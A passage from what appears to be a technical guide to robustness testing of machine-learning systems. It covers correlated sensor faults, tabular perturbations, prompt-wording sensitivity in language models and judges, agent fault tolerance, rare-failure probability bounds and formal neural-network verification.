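Adding disturbances independently causes a similar problem when a system combines several sensors. Suppose a car has a camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and it misses a pedestrian only if both sensors do. Each sensor misses 30% of pedestrians in fog and 2% otherwise, fog occurs on 10% of drives, and the misses are independent once the weather is fixed. If the tester adds fog to each sensor's recordings independently, each sensor misses 4.8% overall, and both miss together in about 23 cases out of 10,000. On a real drive both sensors are in the same fog, so both miss in about 94 cases out of 10,000, four times as many as the test suggests. The first thing to check in any sensor test is whether disturbances shared in use, across sensors or from one moment to the next, are also shared in the test data.

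*FogDrive* handles this more carefully. It simulates driving scenes at several fog densities, using Koschmieder's law for the camera and a law describing how a beam weakens as it travels for the lidar. Because lidar light has to travel out and back, a pulse reflected from a pedestrian 50 m away would return with about 5% of its clear-weather strength at the same fog density as before, while the camera would keep 22% of the contrast.

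In the *FogDrive* experiments, adding radar, which fog barely affects, improved detection at every fog density. Detectors trained on foggy data did better than those given images processed by defogging software. Two standard image-quality scores did not predict detection performance, so a tester can't use cleaner-looking images as evidence of a more robust system.

Hendrycks and Dietterich note that speech researchers have long tested with street noise, background chatter and wind. ISO's draft adds damaged audio files and rare words, such as technical terms borrowed from English, which are part of ordinary German but may hardly occur in the training data.

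In a speech test, the error most worth checking for is a wrongly set noise level. Suppose half of a recording is silence between sentences. The average power of the file is then half the power of the speech. A tester who sets the background chatter 10 decibels below that average has put it 13 decibels below the speech, so the test is milder than "10 decibels" implies. Two laboratories can both report results "at 10 decibels" after using quite different amounts of noise. Testers can avoid this error by measuring the power only while someone is speaking.

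### Tabular data

A credit-scoring model takes a row of values as input, such as an applicant's income, type of job and years with the current employer. Each kind of value is prone to different errors.

| Value | Realistic change | Poor imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Rounding, an outdated figure, or a monthly income entered as an annual one | The same random noise in every column |
| Category | Confusion between similar job types, or a job type added after training | A swap with any other category at random |
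| Missing value | A data source fails and all its columns go blank, or people with low incomes leave the box empty | Blanks scattered at random |

The reason values are missing can matter more than how many are missing. Suppose half of all loan applicants earn 1,500 a month and half earn 3,500, and the software replaces a missing income with the average of the known ones. If blanks occur at random, the replacement is about 2,500, which is too high for some people and too low for others. If a fifth of the lower earners leave their income blank and nobody else does, the replacement is about 2,610, and each of them appears to earn 74% more than they do. A test with random blanks would not reveal that the model is approving loans these people can't afford.

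Adding noise to each column separately can create implausible or inconsistent records. Suppose an applicant started work at 18 in a country where the minimum working age is 16. If the tester adds independent errors with a standard deviation of two years to both age and years of employment, about 24% of the altered records describe someone who started work illegally young. Noise can also make a calculated column disagree with the columns it is based on. An applicant with an income of 3,000 and debt payments of 1,200 has a debt ratio of 40%. Raising the income by 10% should lower the ratio to about 36%, but a tester who changes only the income column leaves it at 40%. If the model gives an odd answer to such a record, the tester can't tell whether the answer is wrong.

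A reviewer of a tabular test should therefore start by checking twenty or thirty altered rows for contradictions. The tester can avoid contradictions by altering the original facts, recalculating every value that depends on them, and discarding any row that breaks a known rule. When columns tend to vary together but no exact rule links them, copying real differences is safer, such as those between two applications the same person made a month apart.

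The population of applicants can change too, even if every record is accurate. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) studied this for tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on many tables and can make predictions for a new table without further training. In experiments on the Adult Income and Diabetes Readmission datasets, the data changed without harming accuracy, so an alarm that responds to any change in the data would give false warnings.

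The paper's explanation is easiest to see with groups. If the model's accuracy *A* within each group *g* stays the same while the group's share goes from *p* to *q*, overall accuracy changes by

Σ_g (*q*_g − *p*_g) *A*_g

The same change in a population can lower a model's accuracy, raise it or leave it unchanged. Suppose renters go from 30% of applicants to 50%. If the model is 90% accurate for owners and 80% for renters, its overall accuracy falls by 2 percentage points. If those figures are swapped, it rises by 2 points, and if they are equal, it doesn't change.

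Since most borrowers repay, a model can also have high accuracy while failing to identify those who won't. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), which looks for the straight-line pattern in tabular data, also compares models by macro F1, a score that gives each class equal weight.

To find groups for which a credit model is unusually sensitive, the tester can record which decisions flipped after a realistic change to the inputs and fit a small decision tree that predicts the flips from the original columns. For example, 4% of decisions might flip overall, but 18% among self-employed people with less than two years of accounts. The search will also pick out groups whose flip rate is high only by chance. Among 200 groups of 100 people, all with a true flip rate of 4%, one or two will probably have a measured rate of at least 10%. The tester should therefore search in one half of the data and measure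 the flip rate of any suspicious group in the other half.

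## Testing language models and agents

People can ask a language model the same question in countless ways, varying the words, spelling, layout or language, whereas a loan application has a fixed set of fields. When the model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as search engines and databases, it must also handle changes and faults in those tools.

### Testing many wordings

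A test of wording has four steps:

1. Collect or write several versions of each request.
2. Check that the versions mean the same.
3. Run each version several times, with the settings that the product will use.
4. Report the distribution of the scores as well as their average.

Records of real requests are the best source for the first step. Without them, testers usually ask another model for paraphrases, which may be more fluent and better spelled than what users write. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) uses synonyms and paraphrases, but also reorders the conditions in a request, changes the date format, adds irrelevant details and inserts corrections partway through.

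How much a test should vary a prompt's wording depends on who writes the prompt. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) tests prompts with typing errors, line breaks and synonyms, but treats a complete rewording as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test. That makes sense for a prompt that the operator writes and can keep fixed, but not for a customer's question, because the customer may reword all of it.

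In the second step, small differences in meaning are easy to miss. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) gives the example of "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick", which are equivalent in many conversations but not when the owner wants to know a dose that depends on the dog's size. Software that looks for synonyms can make cruder mistakes. One example in Alkaeed's study of healthcare questions replaces "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) with "stethoscope".

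A mistake in the instructions around a question can do more damage, because it affects many items at once. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) describe such a mistake in the first version of their test, which they withdrew after review. One instruction swapped the meanings of the possible answers, so a model had to change its answer to give the same judgment, and the test counted that change as instability. The new version automatically checks that paired instructions allow the same answers and that neither reverses the question.

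Suppose a shop tests its customer-service assistant on 300 questions in 12 wordings, three times each, for a total of 10,800 answers. Eleven wordings score between 86% and 90%. The twelfth, which puts the question at the end of a long complaint, scores 71%. The average is 87%, but if 30% of customers write the twelfth way, the assistant's accuracy in use will be only about 83%, so the shop should weight the wordings by how common they are. Twelve wordings may also be too few to reveal a problem. If one in twenty of the wordings that customers use causes errors, a random sample of 12 has a 54% chance of including none.

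### Large swings in older models

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) summarises three influential studies from 2024. In one of them, FormatSpread, Sclar and colleagues kept the words of a prompt and changed only its format, such as the separators, capital letters and spacing. Accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between equivalent formats, but this maximum doesn't show how large the gap typically is.

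Mizrahi and colleagues ran more than 6.5 million evaluations to test paraphrases with 20 models and 39 tasks. The paraphrases changed both the models' scores and their ranking, so a developer could make one model look better than another by choosing a suitable prompt.

In the test of worst wordings mentioned earlier, Cao and colleagues found a gap of 45.48 points between the best and worst wordings for Llama-2-70B-chat. The model scored only 9.38% with the worst. The version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters had a better average than the one with 7 billion, but its results varied more across prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.156 compared with 0.133.

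### Sensitive models or rigid scoring

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this apparent sensitivity comes from the way testers score the answers. If the correct answer is "B" and a model writes "the second option, evaporation", a program that looks for the letter B marks it as wrong. Another common method, log-likelihood scoring, calculates how probable each listed option is as a continuation of the prompt and takes the most probable one as the model's answer. The result can depend on whether the prompt makes a letter, a number or a sentence the likely continuation.

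Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 prompt templates for each set. They compared rigid scoring with a judge, meaning a language model that reads the question, the correct answer and the response, and decides whether the response is right. For Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, rigid scoring gave accuracies from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the range under the judge as 17 points, but 12 scores with that range can't have so small a standard deviation, so the true figure is probably 1.7.)

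The middle columns of the table show how similar the model rankings were across templates, where 1 means that the ranking was the same with every template. For the last column, people judged one model's answers to 50 questions from each set.

| Questions | Ranking agreement, rigid scoring | Ranking agreement, judge | Questions with the same result in all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
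| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | – | 0.81 | 88% |

The judge made most rankings much more stable. On MATH it made no difference, because the rigid method there used algebra software that recognises equivalent expressions. Fixed rules are therefore adequate if they recognise all the correct answers.

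The last column doesn't fit as well with the idea that prompt sensitivity is mainly an artefact. Over all six sets, 73% of questions had the same result in every template, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence of stability. But the other 27% were answered correctly with some templates and incorrectly with others. People judged these answers, so rigid scoring can't explain the differences. Some may be run-to-run variation, since each question was answered only once per template. The rest are like the 110 changed results in the earlier example, which largely cancelled out in the average.

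Later work supports both points. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tests models in English and Spanish, and changes log-likelihood scoring so that each answer option gets the score of its most probable paraphrase. The paper reports that this consistently narrowed the gaps between scores, by 1.5 to 2.5 points on ARC and 0.3 to 1.2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a text. Scoring therefore caused part of the gaps, but these reductions are far smaller than the one for Gemma 2.

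Sadrieh divided the variation in four models' results among its sources. The interaction between the wording and the example accounted for 54% of the variation on average, and for more than 70% on some tasks. A single template was rarely the best or worst for every example, so an operator can't solve the problem by finding one ideal wording.

Testers should therefore check the scoring first when they see the largest swings in accuracy, though changes in individual answers remain a real weakness of the models. Whether rigid scoring is a mistake also depends on the product. In one of Alkaeed's examples, the prompt asks for a diagnosis in a data format with a field named "answer". After a change of wording, the model gives the right diagnosis but names the field "My answer is". A doctor would understand the response, but a hospital program that looks for "answer" would find nothing. If the product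 includes such a program, the tester should score the answers as rigidly as the program reads them.

### Results from 2026

Alkaeed tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on 100 questions from a medical exam collection. The share of valid responses fell by 2 to 3 percentage points when medical terms changed and by 5 to 6 points when the sentence structure changed. On the study's other measures, such as similarity to the reference answer, no model lost more than about 8 points.

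These drops are smaller than the paper's warnings about unsafe advice suggest, but they don't show that the answers were safe. As Alkaeed acknowledges, similarity scores can miss a negation, so "give insulin" and "do not give insulin" might score as close matches. Most of the models are also several years old.

Several tests found little or no effect from rewording. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) used language models to score the reasoning that forecasters give for their predictions. It compared six variations of the prompt with the original on two models and found the scores stable. Most of the statistical tests in the study of task performance described earlier also found little or no effect.

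In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of rewording a model's reasoning and changing its meaning. They gave models choices such as whether to first move a girl out of shallow water or rescue a camera lying in it. When they removed statements like "human safety takes priority" from the reasoning of three Qwen models, the share of choices favouring the person or animal fell by about 10 to 15 percentage points. Paraphrasing those statements did not reduce it. The comparison is useful because the drop after removal shows that the test could detect an effect. But they paraphrased the model's own reasoning, so the result doesn't show how the models respond to differently worded questions.

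*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) studied how models' preferences among countries depend on the setting in which the model is deployed. Changing the setting had a significant effect in 37% of the comparisons of individual decisions, while paraphrasing had one in only 10%. A second test, which compared rankings for each country and trait, detected an effect of the setting in 76% of cases and of paraphrasing in 34%, so even a small effect can be detectable. Because the setting had an effect more often than paraphrasing in both tests, an operator who moves a model to a new application should retest it there, even if the model has passed a test of paraphrases.

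Open-ended tasks may be more sensitive. For *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) asked ten models to invent alien creatures, and three judges counted how many of ten features differed in kind from those of animals on Earth. Scores changed with the wording, so the benchmark averages them over six prompts. The prompts also set different tasks, such as designing a creature for a planet without light, so the average doesn't measure sensitivity to paraphrase alone. No model came first on all six prompts.

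### When the judge is sensitive too

A judge can reduce the errors of rigid scoring, but its verdicts may depend on how its instructions are worded. The tester writes those instructions, so their wording is a controlled factor, but two laboratories that word them differently may get different scores for the same model.

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges on 880 items. In one pair of instructions, the first asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the second whether it was "accurate", and both required a yes or no. For each judge, they compared how often two wordings gave the same verdict with how often a single wording gave the same verdict twice. On average, rewording reduced agreement by 18.1 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. The reduction was 5.7 points for judging whether statements were true, 4.5 for choosing the better of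 two responses and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages.

Models from one company often share training data and methods, so they don't provide independent evidence. Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed for this and set 2 points as the threshold for an average loss that matters in practice. They could conclude that the loss exceeded this threshold for coherence and factual accuracy, but not for the other qualities. They also assumed that the paired instructions call for exactly the same judgment, which no independent person or model had checked.

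Some of the results for coherence show why the subtraction alone can mislead:

| Judge | Agreement, same wording twice | Agreement, two wordings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100.0% | 66.8% | −33.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.2% | 84.0% | −6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (one of two versions tested) | 63.0% | 62.8% | −0.2 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash has the smallest difference but is the least dependable of the three, because it changed 37% of its ratings even when nothing else changed. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret the difference for a judge that repeats its ratings less than 90% of the time.

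*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects. The study gave five judges an original prompt and four rewordings for tasks on 12 datasets. It measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance. If a judge answers yes 90% of the time regardless of the content, two of its runs agree 82% of the time by chance. An observed agreement of 91% is halfway from 82% to 100%, so kappa is 0.5.

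Fleiss' kappa was 0.89 when the prompt stayed the same. After rewording, it was 0.24 according to the paper's text, although the results in its table average 0.40. Ten human annotators given the same reworded instructions reached a kappa of 0.80, but only 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, another standard measure. Judges were most consistent when checking whether an answer followed from the evidence (kappa of 0.69) and much less consistent when rating the general quality of a response from 1 to 10 (0.28). Fleiss' kappa counts a 7 and an 8 as a complete disagreement, which makes ratings on a long scale look especially unstable.

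Other results fall between these extremes. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used a model to label 1,000 work tasks as exposed or not exposed to automation. The labels from three rewordings of the prompt matched the original labels on 84% to 89% of the tasks. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), one judge preferred the same response after a rewording on eight of ten questions and another did so on seven, but ten questions are too few for a precise estimate. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found that changing the format of a judge's prompt altered the judge's agreement with the reference verdicts by more than 5 points in one combination of judge and tested model. In another combination, the effect differed in size and, on hard queries, in direction.

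A tester should therefore keep the judge and its instructions fixed when comparing original and perturbed inputs, and publish the instructions with the result. Repeating part of the test with two or three other wordings of the instructions shows whether the conclusion depends on the wording. Subasic and colleagues suggest combining the verdicts from several wordings. Using all five of their wordings costs five times as much as using one, but they report that a selective version achieved 86% of the gain in robustness at about twice the cost of a single wording.

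### Why wording can change an answer

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account. Inside a language model, a series of layers turns a prompt into lists of numbers called hidden states. Write *h*₀ and *h*₁ for the hidden states of two prompts that mean the same, and *p*(*h*) for the probability of the correct next token. If the two states are close, a first-order Taylor expansion treats the model as a straight line between them:

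log *p*(*h*₁) − log *p*(*h*₀) ≈ *g* · (*h*₁ − *h*₀)

Here *g* is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the log probability changes with each number in the hidden state. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the right-hand side is at most

‖*g*‖ × ‖*h*₁ − *h*₀‖

that is, the length of the gradient times the distance between the states. If the gradient has length 0.02 and the distance is 70, the limit is 1.4, so rewording could change the probability of the correct token by a factor of up to about 4.

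Liu and Chu measured both quantities in small models with up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to keep the limit low. In an image classifier they trained for comparison, images of the same class tended to move closer together through most of the layers. When they forced the hidden states of two prompts to match at one layer of a language model, the model's sensitivity fell.

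The account explains how sensitivity can arise, but a high limit doesn't prove that a model is sensitive. If the difference between the states is at right angles to the gradient, the probability hardly changes, however far apart they are. The approximation also assumes that the states are close, and a distance of 70 is large for that. The comparison with the image classifier is uneven because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's states to length 1 before measuring, so no distance could exceed 2. Still, the limit correlated strongly with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity, so it may help researchers find prompts that need testing.

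### Three kinds of robustness in agents

An agent's wording test needs a different definition of "the same output". Two agents can book the same flight through different searches, so Gupta compares the final state of the booking system instead of the text or the steps. The tester also has to vary the agent's surroundings. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, distinguish three kinds of robustness:

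| Kind | What the tester changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt robustness | The wording of the task, but not its meaning | "Cancel my subscription" becomes "end my plan" |
| Environment robustness | The form of the tools and data, but not their content | Fields in a new order, another date format, a renamed parameter |
| Fault robustness | Whether the tools work | Timeouts, error messages, malformed responses |

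The formula is the same for all three:

*R* = min(*A*₁ / *A*₀, 1)

where *A*₀ is the agent's accuracy under normal conditions and *A*₁ is its accuracy after the change. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks normally and 72% after rewording has a prompt robustness of 0.9.

Like the accuracy ratio described earlier, *R* doesn't show the starting level. Capping it at 1 also biases it slightly downward. Suppose a change has no effect on an agent with 70% accuracy, but chance moves each measured accuracy by about 3 points. The ratio will exceed 1 about half the time, and the formula will reduce those results to 1. The average score will be about 0.98, which suggests a slight weakness that doesn't exist.

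Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require browsing the web and working with files, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent deals with airline customers. They ran each task five times unchanged and used GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of it. They also changed the format of the tools and injected faults with a probability of 20%.

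Most models scored close to the maximum for environment and fault robustness. Prompt robustness varied considerably and improved modestly in the latest models. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but not with a rephrased request. This may be because a failed tool usually returns an error message, whereas nothing alerts an agent that has misunderstood its instructions. The environment tests may also have been too easy, since they covered only some of the changes that agents encounter in practice.

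Robustness did not vary systematically with the difficulty of the GAIA tasks, so tests on easy tasks may help predict robustness on harder ones. But each benchmark was run with only one scaffold, and only 26 of the 50 airline tasks remained after other researchers had found errors in the rest. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy but did not reliably improve measured robustness.

The study also measured consistency over repeated runs. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent completes a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)², so an agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, which makes repeated runs especially important when testing agents. The study calculated overall reliability as an average of consistency, robustness and how well a model's stated confidence matched its results. Over two years, reliability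 improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much faster.

### Faults and recovery

ReliabilityBench combines rewording, faults and repeated runs. Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each model ran in two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and using tools, and Reflexion also has the agent review its failures.

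With Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell from 96.9% with the original requests to 88.1% with the strongest changes, which included irrelevant details and corrections. The drop amounts to 14 more failures in 160 attempts, but the attempts came from only 20 tasks, so they provide less evidence than 160 separate tasks would. Among the faults tested, rate limits lowered success the most. Agents completed 93.75% of tasks under rate limits, sometimes giving up instead of waiting and trying again, and 98.75% when the only faults were timeouts.

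ReAct recovered from 38 of the 47 faults it met (81%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67%). Gupta suggests that ReAct's simpler way of retrying works better, but with so few faults, the difference could be due to chance.

Recovery matters because errors accumulate over a long task. Suppose an agent needs 50 steps, each succeeds 99% of the time independently of the others, and one failed step ruins the whole task. The chance of completing the task is

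0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

or 61%. If a change in the wording or the tools lowers the success rate of each step to 98%, the agent completes only 36% of its tasks. A test of single steps would show a drop of 1 point, but users would see a drop of 25.

If the agent notices and corrects a share *r* of its errors, the chance of completing *n* steps becomes

[1 − *e*(1 − *r*)]ⁿ

where *e* is the error rate per step. With an error rate of 1% and the recovery rates that Gupta measured, an agent would complete about 91% of 50-step tasks with ReAct and 85% with Reflexion. These figures are probably optimistic, because Gupta's agents were recovering from faults in their tools. An agent's own mistakes, such as copying the wrong date, may produce no error message and so go unnoticed.

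The steps of a real task are rarely independent either. Suppose half of all tasks are so easy that every step succeeds, while in the other half each step succeeds 98% of the time. Steps still succeed 99% of the time on average, but the agent completes 68% of tasks instead of 61%. Dependence can also lower the completion rate. Gupta found that when a tool changed the format of its data, the resulting errors carried over into later steps. Testers should therefore measure success on complete tasks of realistic length, and record the step where each failure began so the developer knows what to fix.

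## Bounding the probability of failure

A reliable system may pass every run of a test. This result limits how often the system can plausibly fail, but it doesn't show that the system never fails.

### When no run fails

Suppose each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* runs all succeed is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is only 5%:

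*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

With 3,000 runs and no failures, the bound is about 0.1%. If the true probability were higher, fewer than one in twenty tests of this size would end without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to 0.16%. If engineers fix the cause of that failure, they need 3,000 new runs without a failure to return to the lower bound, because the earlier runs tested a different system.

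The bound depends above all on test runs that include each condition as often as it occurs in use. Suppose the pedestrian detector fails on 2% of foggy drives and on no others. If fog occurs on 10% of drives, the true failure rate is 0.2%. But if only 1% of the test runs are foggy, there is a 55% chance that 3,000 runs will include no failure, and the tester will report a bound of 0.1%, half the true rate. The bound also doesn't apply to a covering array, because a covering array ignores how common each combination of settings is.

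The runs must also be independent. A dirty lens affects every frame of a drive, so 3,000 video frames from 30 drives may provide little more evidence than 30 runs. With 30 runs, the bound is 9.5%. Finally, the tester has to notice the failures. If the check catches only half of them, the bound for 3,000 independent runs doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%.

### Splitting a rare failure into common steps

To show that a failure probability is below one in a million, a tester would need three million runs without a failure. Estimating a failure probability *p* that small takes even more runs. The relative error of an estimate from *n* random runs is about 1/√(*np*), so an error of 10% requires 100/*p* runs, or 100 million when *p* is one in a million. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule.

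Multilevel splitting, a method from the 1950s, replaces the rare event with a series of more common ones. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) describes it as a product of conditional probabilities, each much larger than the final one. The tester needs a score for how close each run came to failure, such as the gap between the detector's confidence and its threshold. The method then works as follows:

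1. Draw 10,000 random perturbations of an image and score each one.
2. Keep the 1,000 that came closest to failure. The lowest score among them becomes the first level.
3. Copy these until there are 10,000 again. Change each copy many times in small random steps that preserve the original distribution, rejecting any step that takes the score back below the level.
4. Set the next level in the same way, and continue until a level reaches failure.

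Each level has a probability of one in ten given the one before, so the sixth level has a probability of 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If the samples at each level were independent, the relative error would be about 7%.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues adapted splitting to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). They tested it on 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of the properties could fail. Splitting found failures for all 172, while ten billion direct samples missed eight of them. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with about 3 minutes for direct sampling. On an image network with about two million parameters, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate.

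The rarer the failure, the more splitting reduces the number of network evaluations needed compared with direct sampling. In the main experiment, Webb and colleagues changed each sample 1,000 times per level. With that setting, splitting takes about 50 million evaluations to estimate a failure probability of one in a million, half as many as direct sampling. For one in a billion, splitting takes about 80 million and direct sampling takes 100 billion.

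*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) reduces the computation by testing only whether the probability of failure is below a critical value chosen in advance. The method replaces only the sample furthest from failure at each step and can work with as few as two samples. The maximum number of steps grows logarithmically as the critical value falls, from 64 at 10⁻¹⁰ to 167 at 10⁻³⁰. The paper tests ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on 100 photographs, randomly changing each pixel value by up to 2% of the brightness range. The network passed at a critical value of 10⁻¹⁵ for 81 of the photographs. Each photograph took about 1,500 evaluations and 34 seconds on average.

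With two samples, the probability estimate is very rough. If the true probability is one in a million, the estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of 30.

Tit and colleagues also compared their decisions with formal verification on 225 cases from ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Their method passed every case that the verifier proved, but it also passed nine in which the property did not hold. They attribute these errors to a critical value that was still too high at 10⁻⁵⁰. Another possible cause is that the samples never reached the region where the failures lie. The theory assumes that each new sample is independent of the one it was copied from, and making 40 random changes to the copy only approximates that independence. All ten repetitions gave the same decisions, but that doesn't rule out either explanation.

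The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 cites both studies. It warns that such methods are not "sound", meaning they can pass a network that violates the property. The organisation must choose the critical probability beforehand, as with the draft's other thresholds.

Newer methods are designed to find failures with fewer evaluations. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) uses the network's gradients, which the earlier methods did not use. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) warns that too few samples per level can make the result substantially inaccurate. It combines splitting with importance sampling, in which the tester draws dangerous conditions more often than they occur and corrects for this with weights. If fog occurs 10% of the time but half the test runs are foggy, each foggy failure counts as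 a fifth of a failure.

Those weights can become very large if the tester misjudges where the failures are. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) therefore draws some of the runs from the nominal distribution, in which each condition is as common as it is in actual use. If half the runs come from that distribution, no weight can exceed 2, so the tester can calculate a bound that holds for a finite number of runs.

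Checking these methods is difficult because direct sampling can't confirm very small probabilities. *SCARCE* (2026) checks its estimator against direct sampling, using a million random changes to each image of a handwritten digit. That is enough to measure a probability of one in 10,000 to within 10%, but too few to measure a probability of one in a billion.

### Carrying an interval through a network

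Formal verification aims to prove that no input in a given set causes a failure. Consider a network with two pixel values, *x*₁ and *x*₂, as inputs:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.8)

*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ + 0.35

The network reports a pedestrian if *y* is above 0. For an image with *x*₁ = 0.6 and *x*₂ = 0.4, *y* is 0.35. To find out whether changing each pixel by up to 0.1 could make the network miss the pedestrian, a verifier calculates the lowest and highest possible values at every step.

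| | Whole range | Lower half of *x*₁ | Upper half of *x*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| *x*₂ | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| *h*₁ | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| *h*₂ | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| *y* | −0.05 to 0.75 | 0.05 to 0.65 | 0.05 to 0.65 |

Over the whole range, the result is inconclusive because *y* might be negative. But no image can produce the value −0.05, because it combines *h*₁ = 0, which requires *x*₁ to be 0.5, with *h*₂ = 0.4, which requires *x*₁ to be 0.7. When the verifier divides the range of *x*₁ in two, *y* stays positive in each half. This proves that the network reports the pedestrian for all the infinitely many images in the range, which sampling could not prove.

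### Solvers, abstract interpretation and the ISO/IEC standard

Calculating intervals is the simplest form of abstract interpretation, in which the verifier passes a shape containing every possible value through the network. More detailed shapes record how the values depend on each other. In the example, *x*₁ raises *h*₁ and *h*₂ equally and cancels out, which leaves *y* = 1.15 − 2*x*₂. The exact range is therefore 0.15 to 0.55, and a verifier that tracks this relation can skip the division into halves. If the software is correct, abstract interpretation never proves a false claim, but its shapes may be too large to show whether a claim is true.

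A solver treats the network as a set of equations and inequalities and searches for an input that makes *y* zero or negative. It finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time. Each "max" creates two cases, so a network with 30 "max" operations can have about a billion combinations. The best current tools combine the two approaches by calculating bounds quickly on graphics processors and splitting the problem wherever the bounds are inconclusive.

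ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in August 2023, explains how to use these methods. An organisation first describes the system mathematically, then states a requirement, and then applies a method that produces a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. The standard describes four kinds of property:

| Property | What the organisation checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | The output stays the same over a set of inputs | A photograph of a car rotated by up to 5 degrees is still classified as a car |
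| Sensitivity | The output varies by less than a threshold | A temperature forecast changes by less than 1 degree when a sensor reading changes slightly |
| Relevance | The inputs influence the output in the expected order | The wheels matter most in identifying a vehicle |
| Reachability | A system acting in its surroundings reaches or avoids certain states | An aircraft never reaches a collision |

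Relevance is the least clear-cut, because two acceptable networks can rely on different inputs and experts may disagree about them. The standard recommends agreeing on a way to resolve such disputes, such as voting. It also requires any comparison of two networks' stability to use the same task, set of inputs and objective. Otherwise a supplier could make one network look more stable by testing it over a smaller range of inputs.

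The standard distinguishes local properties, which concern changes to one test input, from global ones, which hold for all possible inputs. The rotation example is local, so an engineer who proves it for 1,000 photographs has not proved it for the next one the camera takes.

### The size of networks that verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them. Its results on four groups of problems show how much the difficulty varies.

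| Network | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to whether a proof is feasible. VGG-16 is by far the largest of these networks, but its problems include changes to only a single pixel. The transformers are tiny, but their internal operations are harder to bound, and the people who proposed these problems had removed the ones that a simple method could solve. No large language model appears in the competition. The language problems use a classifier with about 4,000 parameters, which receives sentences that another model has converted into numbers. A proof therefore covers the classifier but not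 the model that produces its input.

Training a network to make proofs easier can reduce its accuracy. One classifier in the competition, trained for changes of up to 2 of the 255 brightness levels, is correct on 83.5% of small photographs. The winning tool could also prove for 66.0% of the photographs that no such change alters the answer. For a classifier of the same design trained for changes of up to 8 levels, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. Even for networks trained this way, the winning tool left 22 of 60 deliberately varied problems unsolved.

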